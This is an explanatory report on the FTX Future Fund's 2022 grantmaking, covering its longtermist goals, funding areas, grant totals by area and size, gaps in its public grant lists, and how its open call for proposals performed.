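# The FTX Future Fund: what it set out to do, what it funded and what its record shows

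## What the Future Fund was and what it promised

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments from February to November 2022, aiming to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came from the founders and senior staff of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the fund ended when the exchange collapsed.

### The money and the people

FTX was an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded it in 2019 and later moved it to the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried had earlier founded Alameda Research, a trading firm. He was 29 when the fund began, and Blockworks' launch report, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, put his fortune at $22.5 billion. Most of that wealth was in stakes in his own companies and a token that FTX had issued, so the money available to the fund depended on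 how well the exchange did. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per dollar or hour. Some members "earn to give", meaning they take well-paid work so they can donate the income. According to *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), Bankman-Fried settled on this plan at age 20, worked as a trader and then founded FTX.

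The fund followed longtermism, a strand of the movement which holds that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Bankman-Fried tweeted that billions of people are alive today, but trillions could live great lives if the present generation leaves a better world behind. If so, even slightly reducing the risk of a catastrophe that ends human history could outweigh large benefits to people now living.

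The Future Fund was one programme of the FTX Foundation, through which FTX's founders and executives donated money. An earlier programme, FTX Climate, began in July 2021. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, FTX Climate aimed to make the exchange carbon-neutral and to pay for climate research. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor. Major contributions also came from Caroline Ellison, then co-chief executive of Alameda; Wang, FTX's chief technology officer; and Nishad Singh, its head of engineering. All four worked for FTX or Alameda, so the fund had no major donor from outside FTX's circle.

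Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who came from the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was the fund's chief executive. His colleagues at the launch were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economics researcher; William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism; and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a philosopher and lawyer. Avital Balwit joined by the end of June.

Grants could come from different legal entities. Beckstead explained that the payer could be FTX Foundation Inc, which was a non-profit, a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts), or another source if the money was an investment in a business. For applicants, this was a matter of paperwork until the bankruptcy, when the origin of a recipient's money became a legal question.

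### The announcement of 28 February 2022

Beckstead and colleagues planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly a lot more, depending on how many outstanding opportunities they found. They added that they could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Only the $100 million minimum was a plan for the year. The $1 billion was what the donors could afford, so distributing $150 million in 2022 would not have broken a promise. Even the minimum was double the $50 million that Bankman-Fried had given away in 2021, according to Blockworks.

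The team would fund both non-profits and companies and set no limit on how much an applicant could request. According to *Future Fund*, a profile on the forecasting site Metaculus, every project had to explain how it would raise humanity's odds of surviving and doing well over thousands of years or more.

The fund published a list of fields it wanted to support, which it called its "areas of interest". *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) later sorted the fund's grants under ten such headings, with an eleventh for everything else.

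| Area of interest | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Safe development of AI, including research on making AI systems act as people intend |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | Early detection of new pathogens, faster vaccines, means of rebuilding after a disaster |
| Epistemic institutions | Better ways for a society to find out what is true, such as forecasting and polls of experts |
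| Values and reflective processes | How people and societies arrive at their moral views, including views on the interests of digital minds |
| Economic growth | Growth and innovation, for example through high-skilled immigration |
| Great power relations | A lower risk of war between the most powerful states |
| Space governance | Rules for the settlement of space, worked out before it begins |
| Empowering exceptional people | Finding very talented people, especially in poor countries, and supporting their education and work |
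| Effective altruism | Growth of the movement, services for its organisations and some competition for them |
| Research that can help us improve | Research to guide the fund's own giving |

Under the last heading, the team offered to pay for research that looks for mistakes in the team's own reasoning, or in that of effective altruism and longtermism more broadly. Economist Writing Every Day's *FTX Future Fund*, a blog post from the days after the launch, quotes the offer.

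Alongside these areas, the team listed 38 project ideas that it hoped somebody would take up. One was an early detection centre, which would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and sequence all the genetic material in them to catch pathogens that nobody had yet identified. Another was to buy coal mines and close them, partly to preserve the easily reached fuel that a collapsed civilisation would need to industrialise again. A third was to have skilled forecasters extend a hundred charts of world trends by up to a hundred years. The team also proposed a new university, because it thought academic work had become too incremental and too concerned with status. The ideas ranged in scale from work that a few researchers could do with a modest grant to projects that would need a large organisation.

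The team was most interested in "massively scalable projects", meaning those that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Few projects can spend more without achieving less per dollar, so the application form asked how much a project could use well per year at its maximum scale "down the road". A small first grant could still fit this aim if the project had room to grow.

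Readers of the announcement questioned parts of the plan, and Beckstead replied within days. One thought economic growth was an odd choice, because effective altruists had generally preferred targeted work against particular dangers. Beckstead agreed that the team had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its future potential), such as those from AI and biology. But he wrote that growth still looked good from a longtermist point of view and that the team wanted to see what people would propose. He added that the areas were not listed in order of priority and that the team disagreed about what the order should be. The grants are therefore a better guide than the published list to what the fund valued most.

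Another reader asked why the fund spoke only of humanity and left out other sentient beings. Beckstead answered that the team believed non-human sentient beings had moral standing, but wrote of humanity because it thought the human trajectory was the main thing anyone could influence for the long-run benefit of humans and non-humans alike. An advocate for animals could agree about moral standing and still doubt that influencing the human trajectory is the main way to help non-humans.

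A third question was what the fund would add to the work of Open Philanthropy, which was already active in several of the same fields and seemed to have more money than projects to spend it on. Beckstead called the fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and said the two had very similar worldviews. He hoped the fund would differ in its methods, using an open call for proposals, a regranting programme and perhaps prizes to launch projects that would not have happened otherwise.

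### Four strategies and "bold and decisive tests"

The primary goal Beckstead and colleagues set for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and they named four.

The open call invited the public to apply for money and clearly described the kinds of project the team wanted. It ran until 21 March and drew over 1,700 applications. Regranting gave people outside the fund budgets from which to recommend grants. The Future Fund sought regrantors with good ideas that its own staff would probably miss, and it tended to favour those without easy access to money. Prizes, the third strategy, would reward finished work, though the team admitted that its thinking about them was less developed. It announced its large prize competition only in September, when the Future Fund (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions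 about the future of AI. The fourth strategy was to recruit founders for projects the team wanted to exist, through workshops, headhunting or in-house incubation. Beckstead and colleagues thought this might become their main focus for the year, but by the end of June they had only begun planning and recruiting for one start-up.

The team chose decentralised methods because it was small. It had no programme officers, the specialists who usually choose grants in each field, and it did not yet know how many good ideas each field would yield. Decentralised methods were quick to try, could move a lot of money with little staff time and let outsiders spot what the team might miss. The team also said in advance how it would respond to the results. It would continue or expand methods that worked, and if they failed badly, it would try something entirely different. If decentralised giving in general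 disappointed, staff would take a larger role in choosing grants.

The plan had no standard of success. The announcement included no target for the number of new organisations or the cost per grant, and no date by which a method had to prove itself. By June the team had chosen criteria, including cost-effectiveness, staff time and whether a method found grants the team would otherwise have missed, but it had already seen the results it was judging. A test can still be informative under those conditions, but it is harder to call it decisive.

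### The project ideas competition

The first of the fund's experiments to finish was a small call for project ideas. On the day it launched, the Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for any new idea good enough to join its project list, and more in exceptional cases. Entries were due one week later and had to follow the style of the existing list, with the early detection centre as the model.

The competition drew close to 1,000 entries, about twice as many as the team expected. Beckstead (2022) named six winners on 24 March in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*. Two proposed almost the same project, supplying high-quality data for AI alignment research, and Beckstead expected to merge them. The others were support for independent researchers, a translation service for EA writing, emergency rules for approving medical countermeasures in a catastrophe, and detailed, realistic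 stories of how the future might unfold. A seventh award of $5,000 went to the writer Fin Moorhouse for a separate list of projects, and 15 honourable mentions earned $1,000 each. Prizes totalled about $50,000, and the competition also took a good deal of staff time.

No entry struck the team as worth more than the standard $5,000. Most of the ideas it liked were already familiar and were useful as reminders or clear write-ups, which Beckstead found somewhat surprising. He was still happy to have run the experiment. By the end of June, he and his colleagues were less positive. They said the competition and their public forms for recommending grants and prizes and for expressing interest had all given "less useful information than we hoped", and the team discontinued the forms.

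One reader compared the awards with the forum votes and found that none of the publicly posted winning entries was among the 75 with the most votes. This suggests that the fund and its most engaged public wanted somewhat different things. It does not show that the judges chose badly, because half of the winners had entered privately, and old entries near the top of a very long page collected votes that later ones never had a chance to get. An early favourite with voters, which received only an honourable mention, was a proposal to pay for retrospective evaluations of longtermist grants, including the Future Fund's own.

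The competition's thousand suggestions held few surprises, perhaps because the team's list was already close to complete, or perhaps because a paragraph written within a week is a poor way to convey a new idea. The results could not distinguish between these explanations. They also could not show whether anyone would come forward to carry out an idea, and such people were scarcer than ideas.

### From launch to resignation

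The fund lasted less than nine months. The EA Forum's *Future Fund*, a reference page, lists its main announcements by date. In the fund's last days, the websites of Alameda and of FTX's venture capital arm disappeared within about a day of the news that Binance, a rival exchange, planned to buy the cash-strapped FTX, according to CoinDesk's *Alameda Research, FTX Ventures Websites Go Dark* (2022).

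| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The fund launches its open call, a regranting pilot with 20 people and the ideas competition |
| 7 March | The ideas competition closes |
| 21 March | The open call closes |
| 24 March | Beckstead announces the competition's winners |
| Early April | The regranting programme grows to more than 100 regrantors |
| 10 May | Beckstead publishes clarifications of the fund's approach to grantmaking |
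| 1 July | The team publishes its first update on its grants |
| 23 September | The fund announces its AI Worldview Prize |
| 8 November | News breaks of Binance's plan to buy FTX |
| 11 November | The team announces its resignation; FTX files for bankruptcy |

### Six questions

The announcement contained several promises, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. Was the money given? The plan was to distribute $100 million within the year. With a donor that failed in November, money committed to a recipient and money paid to one can be far apart.
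2. Did it go to the declared areas? The ten headings are so broad that few longtermist projects would fall outside them, so the balance between areas is more informative than the bare fact of a match.
3. Did new people start new projects? A founder may be new to the field, or a project may be one that no other funder would have paid for. Beckstead's reply about Open Philanthropy raised hopes of the second, which is much harder to establish.
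4. Did any project scale? The fund's own definition sets the bar at tens of millions of dollars a year, spent well.
5. Were the funding methods tested? A method that ran for some months has had a trial. A decisive test would also have told the team whether to continue with it.
6. Did the long-term future become more likely to go well? Nobody can observe a change in humanity's odds over thousands of years. The available evidence concerns nearer things, such as whether a funded group finished its work and whether anyone used it, and the step from there to the far future rests on argument.

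## What the grant records show

On 1 July 2022, Beckstead and colleagues reported that the Future Fund had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, more than the $100 million it had planned to distribute that year. Roughly $25 million more was likely to follow soon. Their update is the most complete record of the fund's giving because it breaks down the total by area, size and how each grant came about.

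Regrantors accounted for 168 of the 262 grants, and the open call for another 69. The fund's own team found and decided on the remaining 25, which it called staff-led grants. All the amounts are commitments, and the bankruptcy record is a better source for how much of the money reached recipients.

### Money by area

| Area of interest | Grants and investments | Total | Share of money | Regrants | Open call | Staff-led |
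|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M | 26% | $7M | $3M | $24M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M | 23% | $1M | $12M | $18M |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M | 15% | $11M | $5M | $5M |
| Other | 17 | $16M | 12% | under $1M | $1M | $15M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M | 8% | $3M | $2M | $5M |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8M | 6% | $4M | $3M | none |
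| Economic growth | 9 | $7M | 5% | $5M | under $1M | $2M |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3M | 2% | $1M | under $1M | $2M |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2M | 2% | under $1M | $1M | none |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1M | 1% | under $1M | under $1M | $1M |
| Space governance | 7 | under $1M | under 1% | under $1M | under $1M | none |
| All | 262 | $132M | 100% | $31M | $27M | $73M |

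Some rows are off by $1 million because the team rounded each figure separately, but the grant counts add up exactly. The update also gives the open call's total as $26 million in its summary and $27 million in its detailed section. The higher figure fits the overall $132 million better.

All ten of the fund's declared areas received money. Only 12% of the total fell under "Other", and nearly all of that seems to have been one grant to the grantmaking organisation Longview Philanthropy. The only staff-led item under "Other" was worth $15 million, the same amount as Longview's grant, which was the fund's largest. Longview was to spend it on global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most), nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work, so hardly any money went outside the fund's declared interests.

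Three of the broad headings, effective altruism, biorisk and AI, together received 64% of the money. In March Beckstead had said the fund was more firmly interested in threats such as AI and biology. Those two areas received 38% between them, but the largest single area was the effective altruism movement.

There is a longtermist case for spending on the effective altruism movement, because conferences and student groups can steer people towards AI safety or biosecurity. Some of the benefit may therefore turn up under other headings. But this reduces a risk less directly than paying for work on the risk. In the July update, the team wrote that it would like people in the movement to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level", meaning less about the movement and more about the problems. Yet the team's own staff-led grants made up $24 million of the $34 million in spending on the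 movement. A third of all staff-led money went to effective altruism, compared with about a ninth of the open call's.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, supports student groups and maintains online resources, was due a single grant of about $14 million for general support. Without that grant, effective altruism would have received about $20 million, the same as AI.

A large share of biorisk spending went to companies. HelixNano, a start-up testing a vaccine meant to work against all variants of Covid-19, accounted for $10 million, a third of the area's total. The fund's public list also included investments of $3.6 million in AVECRIS for a genetic vaccine platform, $2 million in Sherlock Biosciences for cheap diagnostic tests and $1 million in Piezo Therapeutics for a new way to deliver mRNA vaccines. If the team counted all four investments under biorisk, they made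 up more than half of the area's total. By comparison, SecureBio, a group working on screening orders for synthetic DNA, early warning of outbreaks and better protective equipment, was due $1.2 million.

AI had the most grants, 76, but came third in money. Two grants of about $5 million each made up half of the AI total. One was a regrant to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model, and the other was the only staff-led AI grant. The remaining 74 averaged roughly $135,000, and many were much smaller, such as $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to research AI safety and $42,600 for Andi Peng's salary and computing costs. AI therefore made up a larger share of the people and projects the fund backed than its 15% share of the money.

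Space governance and great power relations together received only about 2%. Staff made no grants of their own in either area or in epistemic institutions, so any funding for those three fields came through applicants and regrantors. Great power relations may have received slightly more than the table shows, because Longview planned to spend part of its $15 million grant on nuclear weapons policy. The update does not break down that grant.

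The fund made four grants, totaling about $1 million, under the heading "Research that can help us improve", where the team had invited criticism of its own reasoning. It also paid for some criticism of the wider effective altruism movement, including $100,000 in prize money for a contest of critical essays.

Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI and 3% into biorisk. In the open call, about 19% went to AI and 44% to biorisk, while staff put 7% into AI and 25% into biorisk. The overall percentages therefore depend a good deal on how much money went through each route, so they are a poor guide to any settled view within the fund of which area mattered most. If regrantors had spent more of their budgets in the same proportions, AI's overall share would have been higher, even with no change in anyone's priorities.

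Grants linked to universities came to more than $13 million, about a tenth of the June total, according to a press count carried by ABI, an American association of bankruptcy professionals. The count also included at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of over $100,000 each. Among the largest grants to individual academics was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

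### A few large grants and many small ones

| Size | Grants and investments | Share of number | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | 45% | $2M | 2% |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | 39% | $20M | 15% |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | 16% | $109M | 83% |

The mean grant was about $500,000, but few grants were close to that size. Nearly half were below $50,000, and the median was probably not much higher. The three largest, to Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism and HelixNano, totaled about $39 million, or 30% of all funding, compared with $31 million for all 168 regrants.

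Regrants averaged about $185,000, open-call grants about $390,000 and staff-led grants about $2.9 million. Two thirds of regrants were for less than $50,000, while the 11 largest made up about three quarters of the regranted money. Without the three largest items, the staff-led average falls to about $1.5 million. Open-call grants were the most even in size, with 49 of the 69 falling between $50,000 and $500,000.

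Dozens of small grants could fail without much effect on the overall return on the fund's money, while disappointing results at one of the largest recipients would matter a great deal. Small grants count for more in judging whether the fund brought new people into a field, because a few thousand dollars can be enough for a student to spend a summer on research. The fund could easily have a high success rate by number of grants and a low one by dollars, or the reverse.

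The Future Fund hoped to find massively scalable projects, but a large grant is weak evidence of one. The Centre for Effective Altruism's $14 million was general support for existing activities, and Longview was to distribute its money to others. Since scalable projects were meant to start small, a promising one might equally be among the smaller grants.

### How decentralised the giving was

Regranting and the open call accounted for 237 of the 262 grants (90%), so the giving was as decentralised as the fund had planned when measured by number of grants. However, staff-led grants made up 55% of the money.

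Beckstead and colleagues reported the $73 million in staff-led grants alongside the other totals and explained that these grants did not test a scalable funding model. The team made them because it had come across projects it thought were good. More than half of the money committed in the fund's first months was therefore not part of the experiments that were its primary goal for the year.

The team regarded the $15 million Longview grant as another kind of regranting, through an organisation instead of individuals. Counting it as decentralised would cut the staff's share to 44%. But how far Longview counts as an outsider is debatable. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune, reported that Longview's website named both Beckstead and MacAskill among its advisers.

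The June accounts also cover only part of the fund's trial of decentralised giving, which ran into the autumn. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors and grant recommenders (outsiders who could propose grants but had no budget), and by mid-June regrantors had used $31 million. If they had spent the whole allocation, decentralised giving would have overtaken the staff's. By June, a handful of people who already knew the field had been able to commit large sums faster than a hundred newcomers to grantmaking.

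### From $132 million to $160 million

The fund later put its total at more than $160 million. Kahn dated the figure to 1 September 2022 and described the money as awarded. Lokmat Times' *FTX seeks to recover donations made by exchange and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, dated it to the end of September and described the money as committed to over 110 non-profits. That number of recipients is hard to compare with the 262 grants and investments in June, because many of those went to individuals and some recipients appear more than once.

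Other published totals are lower. The EA Forum's reference page puts the fund's grants at around $100 million over its lifetime. ABI repeated the June figure of $132 million as money spent, which is misleading because the June update gave no figure for payments. Neither total is a good measure of the fund's commitments at its peak.

The fund's commitments grew by about $28 million over the summer. The team already had $25 million of likely grants in hand in June, so much of the growth may have come from work that was then nearing completion. The pace slowed, with $132 million committed in the four months after launch and about a fifth as much in the next two. The team had no plans for another open call in those months, which would explain part of the slowdown. The $160 million total was well above the fund's planned minimum and was 16% of the $1 billion it had said it could deploy in principle.

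The later figure has no breakdown by area or size comparable to June's, so the percentages in the tables describe only the first $132 million. The later total may also include an offer that was refused. Kahn reported that the Future Fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that the organisation had received nothing. The grant is not among the entries that were public in late July. If the fund counted it in the $160 million, it made up about a quarter of the increase over the summer.

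### Gaps and errors in the public lists

In addition to its totals, the fund published two web pages naming recipients, one for regrants and one for everything else. It updated them in June and September. Most statements about who received what come from these lists, which were never complete.

In late July 2022 the two pages listed 112 grants worth about $91 million, compared with 262 worth $132 million in the accounts. Regrants were the least complete category, with 46 of 168 listed. The smallest regrant shown was $25,000, although the fund had described more than 20 grants of between $3,000 and $20,000 to university students. No entry seems to match the single staff-led AI grant of about $5 million either. The average grant on the July list was roughly $815,000, well above the true average of about $500,000, and the list left out most of the people who received small sums to study or change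 careers.

Some of the listed amounts are maximums. In the June update, the fund promised "up to" $490,000 to a summer course in machine learning safety, and the list shows the full $490,000. Other amounts cover several years of work, such as $1 million for a researcher and an assistant at the Federation of American Scientists to spend three years on high-skilled immigration and AI policy. At least $19 million of the July entries were investments in companies, which might have returned money to the fund if the companies did well. Adding these investments to gifts gives a fair picture of the fund's activity but overstates how much it was giving away.

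A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps to found new charities, also disappeared from the fund's website. It was listed on 31 August but gone by 9 September, when a reader, Vipul Naik, asked what had happened to it in a comment beneath the launch announcement by Beckstead and colleagues. The recipient might have declined the money, the fund might have withdrawn it, or somebody might have made an editing mistake. Nobody replied in the thread, and the disappearance alone is not evidence for any of these explanations.

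Naik had also noticed that a grant to Michael Robkin for protective equipment appeared in the main list but disappeared when a visitor filtered the page by open call or by staff-led grants, the only two kinds the list was supposed to contain. The June update lists Robkin among the people the open call had brought to the fund's attention, so the grant was real and the website had probably mislabelled it.

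The website stopped working in December 2022, and people used archived copies to find the lists. That month, in the forum thread *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants that were made*, Smith (2022) expected the archived pages to be longer and asked whether they were complete. Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, was fairly sure they contained everything. He first estimated the total at around $100 million, then calculated it as $132,745,920.

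The archived pages date from October and November, after the fund had reported more than $160 million, so the sum is weaker confirmation of the June accounts than it looks. If Abramovitch added up the entries correctly, at least $27 million of commitments never appeared on the public lists. His reply gave only the total and did not list the entries.

Machine-made copies of the lists have introduced further mistakes. One assigns the $250,000 meant for Apollo Academic Surveys, which surveys academic experts, to Apollo Research, an unrelated AI safety organisation. Another dates every grant 27 July 2022, including many that the fund described on 1 July. Such copies are useful for finding an entry, but the recipient, amount and purpose need checking against the fund's own text.

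## The open call for ambitious projects

The Future Fund used the open call to test whether a clear public invitation would bring in good projects that its staff did not know about. The call led to 69 grants worth about $27 million, roughly a fifth of the money the fund had committed by June 2022. The team never meant to spend the year's budget on it. When a forum user wrote that the fund would probably hand out $100 million in two weeks, Beckstead replied that the team was not aiming to do that in its first call.

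### How the process worked

Applicants had three weeks, until 21 March 2022, to complete an online form. The team advertised the call with what it called a "Twitter blitz". Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten many effective altruists read, used *Open Thread 214* to tell anyone with a suitable project to apply. Invezz's *FTX launches the “Future Fund”, pledges up to $1 billion* (2022) gave the deadline to followers of cryptocurrency news.

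The fund set no upper limit on requests. It did not accept applications for less than $100,000, so that it could stay focused, according to an applicant who quoted the rule in the comments under the launch announcement by Beckstead and colleagues. Six of the 69 grants were nevertheless below $50,000, so the team either waived the minimum for these applicants or gave them much less than they had requested. Universities could charge overheads of no more than 10% of a project's direct costs, and for-profit companies had to offer the fund a stake.

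In *Predicting for Good*, Austin and harsimony (2022) posted the full application they had submitted for Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The short form required applicants to describe the project in under 100 words and then set out "very concretely" what they would do in the next few months. Other questions covered the budget, any way the project could cause major harm, and what it would look like after a year if it had gone poorly, just OK or well. Applicants had 50 words to describe any involvement with effective altruism, and founders of projects less than a year old had another 50 each for the most impressive thing they had ever done. New organisations also had to submit a one-minute video that followed the guidelines the start-up investor Y Combinator gives its applicants.

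A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. According to *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022), a second person also read every application, and two or more further experts reviewed most of those the fund went on to support. Staff checked for legal risks, bad publicity and harm to other funders' work before a final sign-off. They seldom calculated a grant's expected benefit, and did so mainly when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund a field at all. In most cases Beckstead considered whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how quickly it seemed reasonable for the budget to grow.

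The team aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. It would probably approve a request for under $1 million within a week if it understood and liked the proposal and saw no serious risk in it. Larger or more complex requests could take longer. The team decided on a large majority of applications in about two weeks but needed more time for about 12%, or some 200 applications, which were more complex, arrived close to the deadline, came from unfamiliar fields or asked for larger sums. About 30 were still open on 21 April, and by 10 May around 99% of applicants had an answer.

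### From 1,700 applications to 69 grants

The June update by Beckstead and colleagues includes enough figures to work out how applications fared at each level of the first reviewer's score. A score of at least 4 meant that an application had some plausibility. Of all applications, 43% reached that score, and the fund supported 9% of those. A score of at least 6 meant that an application deserved fairly close consideration. 20% of applications reached that score, and the fund supported 18% of those.

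If there were exactly 1,700 applications, about 731 scored at least 4, and about 66 of those were funded. About 340 scored at least 6, and about 61 of those were funded. The middle row of this table is the first group minus the second.

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| At least 4 but below 6 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
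| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | under 1% |
| All | over 1,700 | 69 | 4% |

Because the team rounded its percentages, the top group could have received anywhere from 58 to 64 grants, and the middle group anywhere from none to 11. Still, at most 3% of applications in the middle group succeeded, compared with 18% in the top group. Roughly nine in ten grants went to the fifth of applicants with the highest first scores.

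The team wrote that it rejected most applications quickly because they had little to do with its goals, and approved some of the most obvious successes very quickly. It spent much of its time debating "the more borderline cases". The update does not define a borderline case, so we can't tell from the scores which applications took up that time. If they were the ones that scored between 4 and 6, the team did a lot of work for about five grants. Many of the long debates may instead have been about the roughly 280 applications that scored 6 or more but were turned down.

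The figures also do not show how well the first reviewers judged quality. Later reviewers may have seen the first score, and a low one may have discouraged them from looking closely. In that case, the score would have helped cause the rejection, and the close match between scores and grants would be weaker evidence that the first reviewers were right.

The 4% success rate is also a poor measure of how strict the fund was. Commenting on Beckstead's post, a grantmaker who writes as Linch noted that a funder can raise its rejection rate simply by advertising to unsuitable people. Linch gave the example of a Walmart store in Washington, DC, that reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in 2014. The Future Fund advertised widely, and applications squarely about its areas of interest succeeded much more often than 4% of the time, although the team gave no figure.

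### What the team hoped for and what it got

Beckstead and colleagues compared the results with their expectations on six points.

| What the team hoped for | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic founders from neighbouring networks would start projects in the fund's areas | Worse than expected | Most of the interesting applications came from effective altruists or people already working in these areas |
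| Effective altruists would make ambitious proposals that the fund would not otherwise have considered | Somewhat better than expected | Some new and large proposals arrived, such as Ray Amjad's plan for an organisation to find talented young people around the world |
| People would launch massively scalable projects | Worse than expected | Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once |
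| People would take up the fund's own project ideas | About as expected | The published list played a major role in about four funded projects |
| Applicants would introduce the fund to relevant work it might have missed | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere | Several biosecurity grants fitted this description, but the team named only one notable case in AI alignment |
| The call would not take too much time | Worse than expected | It took about twice as long as the team had hoped |

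Overall, the team thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected but had still given a reasonable return on its time and money. It estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent.

The shortage of new founders was the most important disappointment, since a main reason for trying an open call was to launch projects that would not otherwise have happened. The team had imagined attracting people such as technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. It hoped that a clear explanation, wide publicity and an easy form would be enough to get them started. But the team was judging the applications it found interesting, and it did not publish the backgrounds of everyone who applied. Many people from outside the movement may have applied with projects that did not fit. The team complained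 that many applicants seemed to have forced their existing work into one of the fund's areas. One unsuccessful applicant asked for €400,000 to help organisations improve and communicate their social impact, a common aim in philanthropy but one with no obvious connection to humanity's survival.

Three of the funded proposals give a more detailed picture of what the call brought in.

**Manifold's charity prediction market.** A prediction market lets people bet on future events, and its prices indicate how likely traders think each event is. Austin and harsimony proposed letting people bet real money but requiring them to give their winnings to charity. They believed this would comply with US financial regulations. They asked for between $1 million and $2 million. Their first trial would use $10,000 to match donations and aim for 1,000 users. Asked about maximum scale, they wrote that such markets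 could plausibly direct $1 billion a year within five years. Manifold later reported receiving $500,000 from the Future Fund for the programme, the lowest of the three budgets in the application.

This was close to what the team meant by a scalable project, because it could start small and grow only if people used it. But longtermist funders already knew the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, had given them $200,000, and a Future Fund regrant was already going to Manifold's main business. In this case, the call brought in a new proposal from people the fund could have found in other ways.

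The fund gave $250,000 to launch **Apollo Academic Surveys**, which collects the views of academic experts in many fields and publishes them for free. The team believed that its list of project ideas, which included "expert polling for everything", had strongly influenced the proposal. It said the same of a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment to predict how charts from Our World in Data would continue. The ideas competition had added little to the list, but the list helped at least a few people decide what to build.

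**Inactivating viruses with radiation.** Justin Mares received $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could make viruses harmless. The team listed this among the biosecurity projects it might have missed without the open call, along with work on sterilisation at the University of Ottawa, protective equipment at Virginia Tech, and ways to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. Several of these applicants belonged to universities or research institutes. They may have done well because they already had laboratories, colleagues and half-formed plans when the call opened. Space governance has fewer such established groups, and the team's rough ideas in that area prompted fewer interesting proposals than it had hoped.

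The application form may have encouraged the requests for enormous sums. The team wanted projects to start no larger than necessary, but it also invited applicants to include a "maximally ambitious" budget and to say how much they could spend each year at full scale. Applicants could easily conclude that a bigger number would be more attractive. The update gives only one clear example of a massively scalable project, the Atlas Fellowship for talented high school students, and that was funded through a staff-led grant rather than the open call.

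### Was three weeks long enough?

In the most popular critical comment on the June update, the user Locke_USA asked whether the three-week deadline gave people outside the movement enough time to develop a coherent idea worth funding, especially those with full-time jobs. If it did not, the user argued, the results should not much change anyone's opinion of whether such founders exist.

Another reader, Minh Nguyen, did not hear about the fund until mid-April, despite knowing people in effective altruism, following Bankman-Fried on Twitter and applying for a different fellowship at the time. Nguyen learned of it only because Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, shared one of the fund's posts. If someone with those connections could miss the call, a founder with only a passing interest in existential risk could too. Other people wrote in the launch thread that they had found the call after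 it closed.

More than 1,700 applications arrived within three weeks, which is some evidence that the deadline did not stop people from applying in general. But applying for money to continue existing work is much easier than starting something new. A founder who had just discovered the fund would have needed to choose a problem, learn enough about it to propose something useful, decide whether to leave a job and perhaps find a partner. The results fit this explanation, since the call did better at finding existing biosecurity work than at persuading new people to launch projects.

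Some potential applicants also had a reason to wait. When people asked in March about later rounds, Beckstead and colleagues had no dates, but Beckstead said there would probably be more calls. Anyone who needed six months to prepare could reasonably have planned to apply next time. In April, James Lucassen, a forum user, suggested that the fund accept ideas continuously and assess them in rounds, because good ideas can come at any time. That would also have tested the supply of founders better, since the fund could have seen whether more came forward as the news spread.

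The team could fairly conclude that a three-week call, opened on the day the fund became public, was a poor way to recruit new founders. It had much less evidence about what a longer or permanent call would achieve. Its conclusion about scalable projects is somewhat stronger, because the team could see that applicants had responded to its encouragement to think big but had misunderstood it. Clearer instructions might still have helped. The finding that review took twice as long as planned depends least on the deadline, although a longer call would have spread the work out.

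### Did fast review favour familiar names?

Two days before the deadline, a commenter called MatthiasSa warned that a small team judging many short proposals might rely on applicants' reputations, which would favour people at elite universities or well-known effective altruist organisations. MatthiasSa accepted that this could be partly rational, since a good record is evidence of ability, but thought it would discourage promising outsiders and send more money to groups that already had plenty.

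Parts of the process made this possible. Reviewers saw each applicant's involvement with effective altruism, and the application gave a founder's greatest achievement half as much space as the project summary. Outside experts gave some protection, but the fund consulted them mostly on applications that had already done well. A talented outsider's proposal might never have reached an expert if the first reviewer gave it a low score.

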